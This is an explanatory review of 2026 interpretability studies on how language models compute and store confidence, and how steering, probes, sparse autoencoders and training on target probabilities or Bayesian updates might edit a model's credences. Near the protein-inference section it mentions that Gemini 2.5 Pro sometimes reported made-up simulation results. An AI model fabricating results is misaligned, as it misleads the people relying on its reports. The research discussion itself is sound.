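A model might work out how sure it is only when someone asks, or it might form that estimate while answering and store it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities by showing Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence with a phrase such as "Almost certain". A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the later request. If they already contain information about confidence, the model must have computed it before it was asked.

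Steering at the line break shifted the stated confidence in both directions, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering one token later had no effect. Steering at the colon just before the rating worked best at layers 30 to 35. This later peak suggests that the model stores a confidence signal at the line break and retrieves it when it states a rating.

The activation at the line break might instead store the content of the answer, which would also affect the rating. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues copied that activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the text hadn't changed. Copying between two high-confidence questions didn't produce the same drop, so the activation carries information about confidence that transfers between questions.

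In another experiment, the researchers replaced the activations of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so that the model no longer had access to its answer. The model's stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activation only at the line break recovered some of that confidence, which suggests that the stored signal is one of several inputs to the final rating.

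The position of this signal seriously limits its use for editing beliefs. The signal appears at the line break, after the model has generated its answer, so steering there affects only the model's later statements about the answer, not the answer's probability.

Steering just before the answer had no effect on stated confidence in this experiment, although the abstention study steered the same model at that position. The two studies may have found separate controls, one for whether Gemma answers and another for how it rates an answer. They used different questions and vectors, so the comparison is only suggestive. But the abstention study also found that token probability and stated confidence were only modestly correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4), and that each helped predict abstention after controlling for the other.

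### Being right and sounding sure

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used different prompts to separate correctness from stated confidence. With one prompt, they asked the model only for an answer. With another, they asked how confident it was that it could answer correctly, without letting it answer. With a joint prompt, they asked for both. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on questions about mathematics and general knowledge.

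They trained one probe on the answer-only prompt to predict how often the model would get a question right, and another on the confidence-only prompt to predict the confidence it would state. Both probes worked fairly well on Qwen, with R² reaching 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence, but their directions were nearly perpendicular: the cosine similarity between them stayed below 0.04. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

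Miao and Ungar conclude that the model probably keeps separate signals for how likely it is to be right and how sure it says it is. However, perpendicular probes can give similar readings. If two entries in the activation vector always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first is perpendicular to one that reads only the second, but their outputs also rise and fall together.

Miao and Ungar also compared directions computed by subtracting average activations. With the confidence-only prompt, the directions for high stated confidence and high accuracy partly agreed, with a cosine similarity of up to +0.26. With the joint prompt, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so a vector that makes the model sound surer also moves its activations away from those that accompany right answers. They found that steering with the joint prompt did make the model less accurate.

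The researchers built their steering vector by asking the model each question with 11 different instructions about how confident to be. They compared its activations when it stated confidence above 75% with its activations when it stated confidence below 25%. Because both groups contain the same questions, differences in difficulty cancel out. But the model's knowledge was also the same in both groups. Only the instructions differed, so the vector may represent how confident the model was told to sound.

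The table shows average stated confidence, in per cent, at several steering strengths. An α of 0.75 adds a vector three quarters as long as an average activation, so these interventions are much larger than those in the abstention study.

| Model and questions | α = −0.75 | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mathematics | 18.2 | 45.3 | 71.4 | 85.8 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 38.7 | 51.8 | 64.9 | 85.9 |
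| Mistral, mathematics | 23.1 | 64.7 | 88.6 | 99.0 |
| Qwen, mathematics | 29.3 | 66.0 | 84.3 | 92.5 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 52.6 | 60.2 | 62.8 | 64.1 |

An editor could get Llama to state about 70% confidence on mathematics by setting α to 0.5. The same setting produces 63% to 89% in the other rows, and each figure is an average over many questions.

Miao and Ungar therefore adjust the steering for each question. They use a probe to estimate how likely the model is to be right, then steer its stated confidence towards that estimate. They report that this improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The method comes close to setting a model's stated confidence to a chosen value, but it changes only the stated confidence, because the model answers the question in a separate run without steering.

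### Credence in a claim or confidence in general?

A model's confidence is its credence in whichever answer it favours, so raising its confidence can lower its credence in a particular claim. Suppose a model has a 40% credence that a bridge is closed, and an editor wants to raise it to 70%. Asked about the bridge, the model would answer "open" with 60% confidence. A vector that increased its confidence in its answers would raise that 60%, so its credence that the bridge is closed would fall.

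If the editor really raised the model's credence that the bridge is closed to 70%, the probability of "yes" should rise to 70% when someone asks whether the bridge is closed and fall to 30% when someone asks whether it is open. The model's credence in related claims should change by the right amounts. For example, if it thinks the bus has a 90% chance of being late when the bridge is closed and a 20% chance when it is open, its credence that the bus will be late should rise from 48% to 69%. Its choices should change too, so if it recommends a detour whenever a closure is more likely than not, it should now recommend one. Its credence in unrelated claims should stay the same.

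None of the three steering studies ran this test. The abstention study measured whether the model chose to answer or abstain, and the probabilities behind that choice, but didn't check related claims. The other two measured stated confidence, either after the model had answered or without an answer. Each study applied one vector to hundreds of unrelated questions, so the simplest interpretation is that steering changed a general readiness to answer or to sound sure.

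### Changing what a model computes from

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran a test of this kind on an artificial problem. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. In one version, the moves behave like turning and flipping a square card. A quarter turn followed by a flip leaves the card half a turn away from where the reverse order would. The model therefore has to keep track of the order of the moves, because counting turns and flips isn't enough to find the card's position.

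Shih and colleagues changed the model's activations at the token that recorded this order-dependent part of the state, but left the text unchanged. In the card example, the text would still show the card's true position, while the activations would represent the card as half a turn away. If the model computed from the edited activations, it would apply the next move to the false position. It did so 91% of the time in this version and 80% in a similar one with different rules. Random edits of the same kind produced that result about 2% of the time.

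The edit might simply have pushed the model towards a particular answer. To rule this out, they kept the edited state and changed the next move, and the model's answer usually changed to match. They also copied in an activation from another sequence that had led to a different continuation. Even in the version where the edit worked less well, the model's answer followed the move it was given on 80% of items and the other sequence's continuation on 20%. The model evidently treated the edited activation as a state and calculated its answer from it.

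The same design would work for credences, with new evidence in place of the next move. After an edit raised the model's credence that the bridge is closed from 40% to 70%, a researcher could give it a report that is three times as likely if the bridge is closed as if it is open. Bayes' rule gives 87.5% from the edited credence and 67% from the original. If the report were instead three times as likely when the bridge is open, the results would be 44% and 18%. An edit that only made the model output "70%" would match none of these. The test needs a model that handles evidence well without an edit, and some researchers have intervened on beliefs in models trained on Bayesian updates.

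Shih and colleagues also show that successful steering may not work by putting the model into the state it is normally in when it performs a task. They steered Qwen to put verbs in the past tense and Llama to translate English words into Spanish, using vectors averaged over examples of each task. If these vectors recreated the model's normal state, copying in the normal activation should work too. But copying it at one layer had less than 2% of the effect of copying it at that layer and every later one.

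The steering vectors achieved 54% of that effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but only because they were 77 and 26 times as long as the normal change in activation. When Shih and colleagues shortened the vectors to the normal size, the vectors had very little effect. The full-length vectors produced the right words without recreating the normal state at that layer. The same could be true of a vector that makes a model say it is 70% sure, especially one that is three quarters as long as the activation it changes.

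### Separate features for uncertainty and error

A steering vector may combine several signals, which a sparse autoencoder can help separate. This small network learns to represent each activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a list of many thousands. Researchers hope individual features will be easier to interpret than raw activations, and they can switch one off to see what changes.

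Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, applied sparse autoencoders to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They gave the models four-option exam questions and measured uncertainty by the entropy of the four probabilities,

H = −Σ p log p,

which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all four are equally likely. They took the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain.

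Features counted as uncertainty features if they were more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right ones. Incorrectness features came from comparing confident wrong answers with confident right ones. In Llama, 700 features were associated only with uncertainty, 255 only with incorrectness, and 102 with both.

Switching off a single uncertainty feature in Llama lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points in the worst case. Switching off an incorrectness feature changed accuracy by an average of only 0.03 points. Incorrectness features accompany mistakes but don't seem to affect the answer individually.

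However, the division into types depends on the cutoff between confident and uncertain. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median instead, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept their label, and most of the others became associated with both properties. Single features may also be too small a unit to study. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model, no single feature explained more than 6% of the variation in correctness, while linear probes explained at least 35%. A signal spread over many features could affect answers even if switching off any one of them did nothing.

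Patel and colleagues also switched off 55 of the features associated with both uncertainty and incorrectness. Llama's accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 63.0%, while its average entropy fell from 0.824 to 0.205. This would be a bad way to set a credence, though they present it as an improvement. The top answer's probability is at least 1 − H/(2 log 2), where H is the entropy, so the model gave its top answer an average probability of at least 85% but was right only 63% of the time.

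### Changing uncertainty while keeping the answers in order

An editor who lowers a model's confidence in an answer has to decide where the remaining probability should go. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" Llama 3.1 8B gave most of the probability to the right day and most of the rest to neighbouring days. Its average activations for the seven days formed a loop in calendar order.

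Ordinary steering moves the activation in a straight line from one day to another, which cuts across the loop. Partway along, the probability jumped between days that aren't next to each other, and words that weren't days sometimes became more probable than any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues instead moved the activation along a smooth curve fitted through the seven averages, which they call a manifold. The probability then passed through the days in order. Across four tasks, outputs along the fitted curves were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs than those along straight lines.

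In a further experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues varied Llama 3.1 70B's uncertainty by asking it to add more days, up to 20. They grouped the questions by the number of days added. Each group formed its own ring, and the rings were stacked in a shape like a curved cylinder. Steering around any of the first three rings kept the days in order, but entropy was higher on each successive ring. The model therefore seems to represent the answer by position around a ring and its uncertainty by position along the cylinder.

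Wurgaft and colleagues suggest using this structure to calibrate a model's confidence, but the steering they report goes around the rings. A more direct test would keep the day fixed, move from one ring to the next, and check whether this can bring the probability of that day to 70%, with the other 30% on nearby days. Weekdays are also an unusually easy case because their order is well known. If an editor wants the model to be less sure that the Space Needle is in Seattle, there is no obvious order of cities over which to spread the remaining probability.

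### Making an intervention last and tying it to one claim

All these interventions change activations only during a single run, and the model returns to normal once they stop. The vectors for abstaining and stated confidence aren't specific to any claim, and neither is switching off features. Moving an activation around the ring of weekdays selects a particular answer, but the same activation could be inserted for any question in the task. The swap at the line break affects the rating of one answer, but the copied signal can come from a different question. Only the edit to the card's position changes a specific piece of information that the model then uses, and it lasts only for that sequence of moves.

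A steering vector would be easy to make permanent. Adding the same vector at every token is equivalent to adding a constant to the layer's output, and an editor could build that constant into the model. This would raise or lower the model's confidence about everything. ROME ties each stored vector to a particular subject, and an editor could try storing a confidence vector in the same way. The change would last and would mostly affect that subject, but a vector stored under "Space Needle" would alter the model's confidence about the tower's height and age as well as its location.

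## Training on target probabilities and on Bayesian updates

To make a lasting change to one claim, an editor can also put the desired probability into the training target. ROME's loss has no target probability, but the standard loss for training language models can easily include one.

### How a target of 70% works

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, Paris and Seattle. Let z be the logit for Paris minus the logit for Seattle, so that the probability of Paris is p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If the target probability for Paris is t, the loss is

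L = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p).

The forecasting probe of Sarfati and colleagues had the same loss, except that the number came from how often the forecasts were right. Here the editor chooses it. Training changes z in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is simply

dL/dz = p − t.

When the slope is negative, training raises z and therefore p.

| Probability of Paris | Slope with a target of 1 | Slope with a target of 0.7 |
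|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.60 |
| 0.40 | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| 0.70 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | +0.20 |

A conventional edit has a target of 1, so training still pushes the probability of Paris up when it is at 70%, a third as strongly as at 10%. With a target of 0.7, training stops pushing at 70% and pushes the probability back down if it overshoots. The stopping rule would also have to change, because ROME stops when its loss falls to 0.05, and a loss with a target of 0.7 never falls below 0.61. Subtracting this minimum from the loss gives a KL divergence, which is zero when the model hits the target.

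Moving from 10% to 70% raises z from −2.197 to 0.847. The difference is about 3.04, the logarithm of 21. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds of Paris go from 1:9 to 7:3, which is 21 times higher. For this one belief, a target of 0.7 therefore has the same effect as evidence that is 21 times as likely if the Space Needle is in Paris as if it is in Seattle.

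The editor can reach the same optimum without putting a probability in the loss. If 70% of the training answers are "Paris" and 30% are "Seattle", each "Paris" contributes a slope of p − 1 and each "Seattle" a slope of p. The average is

0.7 × (p − 1) + 0.3 × p = p − 0.7.

The disadvantage is noise. Even when the probability is exactly 70%, each "Paris" raises it and each "Seattle" lowers it by more than twice as much, and these changes cancel only on average. Ten randomly drawn answers will often include six or eight that say "Paris", and a model trained repeatedly on those ten would settle near 60% or 80%.

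### Training models to match a stated distribution

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tried both kinds of target on 12 open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They prompted each model for one random number from a specified distribution, such as a Gaussian with a given mean and spread. Language models are usually bad at this and return the same few numbers again and again.

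Most of the answers contain several tokens, so the researchers had to turn a distribution over whole answers into a target for each token. For example, if New York should have a probability of 40%, New Delhi 30% and Paris 30%, the first token "New" needs a target of 70%. After "New", the target is 40/70, or about 57%, for "York" and about 43% for "Delhi". These targets also determine how the remaining probability is distributed.

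Baldelli and colleagues trained one version of each model on such token-by-token targets and the other, in the ordinary way, on whole answers drawn from the distribution. Both versions learned from 1,988 prompts covering 24 families of distributions. The sampled version needed about ten times as many training steps (1,988 versus 189), because one answer contains much less information than a full set of probabilities.

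Baldelli and colleagues tested the models on 12 other families of distributions. One was the Bernoulli distribution, which has only two outcomes and so comes closest to the choice between Paris and Seattle. For each test prompt, they drew 1,000 numbers from the model and measured how far these lay from where the target distribution would put them. The typical error fell by a factor of two to four. In Qwen3-14B, for example, it fell from 0.246 to 0.097 with token-by-token targets and to 0.116 with sampled answers. An error of 1 would equal the width of the range that holds the middle 90% of the distribution. With the same number of training steps, the two methods showed no statistically significant difference.

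The training also affected requests unrelated to mathematics. When the researchers asked Qwen3-14B 100 times for a random city, animal or similar item, an average of only 11% of its answers were distinct. Training on token-by-token targets raised this to 49%, and training on sampled answers raised it to 36%. Variety increased in eight of the 12 models, but fell in the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models.

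More variety can come with less useful output. With token-by-token targets, GPT-OSS-20B gave more distinct answers on a benchmark of open-ended requests, but its score for useful variety dropped from 3.8 to 2.2. In another test, models had to write medical exam questions with the correct option spread evenly over A, B, C and D. Most models came closer to an even spread, but several of them produced fewer usable questions.

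Many models also became worse at arithmetic word problems, perhaps because they had been trained to give short answers without reasoning. But most predicted ordinary text at least as well as before, so the training hadn't simply flattened all their probabilities.

These results show that a model can learn to produce intermediate probabilities accurately. However, the prompts stated the distribution, so the models learned to follow a description rather than to hold a particular belief. An edited model would have to give Paris 70% without seeing that figure in the prompt. The vote-share edits by Qiu and colleagues are closer to this, since they stored a distribution in the weights for each question.

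### Doubt or variety?

A model can sample "Paris" 70% of the time without being 70% sure of anything, just as someone can follow an instruction to draw a red ball 70% of the time without doubting the colour of any ball. Baldelli and colleagues make a similar distinction, using "calibration" to mean matching a target distribution rather than expressing uncertainty about what is true.

The same ambiguity affects questions of fact. Suppose an editor trains a model to answer "coffee" 70% of the time and "tea" 30% of the time when someone asks what Maria drinks at breakfast. The model might learn that Maria varies her drink and has coffee on 70% of mornings. Or it might learn that she has the same drink every morning, with a 70% chance that it is coffee and a 30% chance that it is tea. Both beliefs give "coffee" a probability of 70%, so they produce the same training loss.

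The difference appears once the model learns what Maria drank on Monday. If she varies her drink and had coffee on Monday, the probability of coffee on Tuesday is still 70%. If she always has the same drink, it rises to 100%. Before the model learns Monday's drink, the probability of coffee on both days is 49% in the first case and 70% in the second.

An editor who wants the model to be uncertain could therefore try training it on documents that each mention Maria's breakfast several times, where every mention is of coffee in 70% of the documents and of tea in the rest. This would at least teach the model that one mention is evidence about the next. But it might still learn that different writers disagree about Maria, and be no less certain about what each of them will say.

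Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities change when it answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with each of its answers added to the prompt before the next. A coherent model may change its probabilities after each answer, but the changes should average to zero. For example, if it gives option A 70% now and would give it 80% after choosing A, it should give A about 47% after choosing anything else, because 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.47 ≈ 0.7.

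The model failed this test at first because its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned it, using its later probabilities as targets for its earlier ones. These targets are also graded, but they come from the model rather than an editor. Fine-tuning made the drift much smaller and left accuracy about the same.

Fine-tuning had a mixed effect on calibration. On a set of science questions, the original model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.125 when asked directly. The fine-tuned model had an ECE of 0.085 when its prompt included five sample answers, but 0.194 when it included only one. Kim and colleagues conclude that this kind of coherence is necessary for Bayesian reasoning but doesn't guarantee good calibration. The coherence test also can't distinguish doubt from variety. Both beliefs about Maria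 pass it, since 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 and 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 both equal 0.7.

### Giving the model evidence instead of a number

An editor could instead give a model evidence and rely on the model to work out the new probability. This works only if the model responds to evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this with token probabilities. In one example, a model completes the sentence "My favourite author is" with either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. They measured how much the odds of Austen over Shakespeare changed when the speaker first mentioned a preference for "social observers". They also divided the probability the model assigned to that preference after the speaker named Austen by the probability it assigned after the speaker named Shakespeare. This ratio is the model's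 own likelihood ratio, and under Bayes' rule the odds should change by the same factor.

Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the observed change in the log-odds and the expected change, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Calculated over 6,460 combinations of names, evidence and earlier conversation, it ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 with 14.8 billion parameters. Across models from five families, it correlated strongly with the logarithm of the number of parameters (r = 0.906).

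But a correlation does not measure whether the changes are large enough. A model that always moved its log-odds by half the right amount would still have a correlation of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the observed changes against the expected ones, which should be 1. The slope was below 1 in every model, and 0.48 in the largest Qwen model. With a slope of 0.48, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 21 would multiply the odds by about 4.3, so a credence of 10% would rise to about 32% instead of 70%.

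The models also often updated in the wrong direction. The largest Qwen model moved its odds in the direction its own likelihoods implied in 76% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Imran and colleagues can't fully explain why the updates were too small, but they suspect it is related to the evidence sentences being much less probable than the names. They tested only base models, without chat training, and didn't let them reason before answering.

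Reasoning makes a large difference. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the prior probability of each class, the probabilities that govern the experiments, and the results so far. The model had to choose experiments and state the probability of each class after every result.

Without reasoning, all five models tested ended up giving the correct class at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an exact Bayesian reasoner that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B identified the proteins as well as the Bayesian reasoner did. Most of the remaining mistakes were in arithmetic.

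A harder version has no simple formula for the answer, which has to be approximated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and sometimes reported made-up results. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact reasoner again.

In these worlds, the prompt contained every probability the model needed, so the task was mainly calculation. Real evidence, such as a newspaper report, rarely comes with a likelihood ratio. Filbry and colleagues partly addressed this with a game of 20 Questions, in which the models had to judge for themselves how well each animal fitted the answers. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B's probabilities stayed mostly consistent with its own judgements for up to ten questions.

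For editing, the more serious problem is that the updated belief is lost when the conversation ends. In a separate test, Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film's rating reaching a certain level. They looked for clear violations of probability rules, such as giving a narrower outcome a higher probability than a broader one that includes it. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked all the questions in one conversation, Gemini's answers were contradictory in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma's in one out of 30. The models can evidently keep their probabilities consistent with numbers already in the conversation, but that doesn't mean they have a stored credence that they would report again in a new one.

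### Learning from a Bayesian's recommendations

Fine-tuning can make a model respond better to evidence without having it write out its reasoning. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models from earlier work on a flight recommendation task. The user has fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted.

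The researchers compared two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B. They trained one on the user's true choice in every round and the other on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which starts with no knowledge of the user and updates its beliefs after each choice. Even in the fifth round, this assistant picks the user's preferred flight only 81% of the time. But its recommendations always reflect the evidence available at that point, whereas the user's true choice in the first round depends on preferences that no assistant could have known yet.

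Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the models with the assistant at three levels.

| Level | What the researchers compared | Trained on the assistant | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Agreement with the assistant's recommendation | 84% | 69% |
| Choice policy | Correlation with the assistant's uncertainty about the flights | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Beliefs | Divergence of probed beliefs from the assistant's, before round five | 0.25 | 0.40 |

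The original Gemma agreed with the assistant about a third of the time, which is no better than guessing. Lower scores are better for the beliefs, and a probe that treated every preference as equally likely would have scored between 0.62 and 0.77.

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes to read the assistant's probabilities for each preference from the models' activations. The probes recovered the assistant's beliefs before the latest round and, less accurately, its beliefs after it. They also recovered the size of an earlier update. This information appeared in the middle layers, from about layer 15 onwards. The training examples contained only recommendations, so the models must have learned to represent these probabilities by imitating choices that depended on them.

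The match was far from perfect, since the model trained on the assistant gave its chosen flight an average probability of 74%, against 46% for the assistant. The assistant's figure depends on a setting for how strongly it favours better flights, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean the model was too sure of the user's preferences. However, the decoded beliefs were too certain when the researchers made some of the user's choices random. Tsvilodub and colleagues think this may be a flaw in the probes, which they trained only on consistent users.

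### Changing the beliefs directly

The researchers also intervened on the activations to test whether the models used the beliefs that the probes recovered. For each preference, such as a liking for cheap flights, they averaged the activations from the 500 training conversations in which the assistant held that belief most strongly. They mixed this average in equal parts with the model's activations in a new conversation. As with activation steering, the weights stayed the same.

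They checked whether the model's recommendation changed when the assistant's would have, and stayed the same when it wouldn't have. Their measure averaged the model's success in these two kinds of case, so a model that never reacted would score 0.5. The model trained on the assistant scored 0.77, while the one trained on true choices scored 0.52. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

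Tsvilodub and colleagues also swapped the averaged activations between the two models. The model trained on the assistant dropped from 0.77 to 0.61 with the other model's activations, while the model trained on true choices rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Better beliefs therefore helped but didn't bring the second model up to 0.77, so the models also seem to differ in how they use their beliefs.

Another test supports this. The researchers used the assistant's own formula to calculate the best flight from each model's decoded beliefs. This raised agreement with the assistant only from 84% to 86% for the model trained on the assistant, but from 69% to 78% for the model trained on true choices. The second model apparently held useful information about the user that it didn't use.

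The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers chose the layers and tokens for the intervention to suit the model trained on the assistant. The other model may use its beliefs at other layers or tokens. The intervention also set the model's belief to near certainty that the user liked or disliked something, so it doesn't show whether one could set a belief to 70%.

The intervention also had to be large. Changing one layer at one position had no effect, and the successful version covered eight layers and 33 tokens. This may be because the model has no single running belief to change and instead recomputes much of its belief from the whole conversation, which would make it hard for an editor to find a place to store a new one. That explanation fits what Tsvilodub and colleagues found when they blocked some of the connections between tokens. Agreement with the assistant fell from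 84% to 56% when the model could only pass its conclusions from one round to the next, and to 68% when it could only gather the evidence from all the rounds at the end.

### A fixed number or a rule for updating

Training on a fixed target and applying a learned update rule produce the same result from only one starting probability. The table compares training on a target of 70% with a perfect Bayesian update on evidence whose likelihood ratio is 21.

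| Credence before | After training on a target of 70% | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 18% |
| 10% | 70% | 70% |
| 40% | 70% | 93% |
| 70% | 70% | 98% |

A fixed target is better if the editor already knows the right final credence, perhaps from a panel of forecasters. It doesn't require an accurate measurement of the model's starting credence, and repeating the training does no harm. If the editor knows only how strong the new evidence is, the Bayesian update rule is better, because a fixed target would be a guess. But the rule can count the same evidence twice. If one document containing a report raises the model's credence from 10% to 70%, a second document containing the same report could raise it to 98%.

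Training a model on a target of 70% changes its answer to one question but doesn't specify how it should respond to later evidence. Bayesian fine-tuning changes how the model responds to a certain kind of evidence but doesn't give it a lasting belief about any particular user. It is also unclear how widely the learned rule applies, since Tsvilodub and colleagues tested theirs only on flights.

An editor could combine them by applying Bayes' rule once, outside the model, and training on the results. Hase and colleagues calculated exact posteriors for their artificial world but used them only to judge the edits. They could also have used them as training targets. For the bridge that might be closed, the targets would be 70% for the closure and 69% for a late bus. Another target could cover how the belief should change with new evidence. If the prompt also contained a report that is three times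 as likely when the bridge is closed as when it is open, the model should answer 87.5% for the closure.
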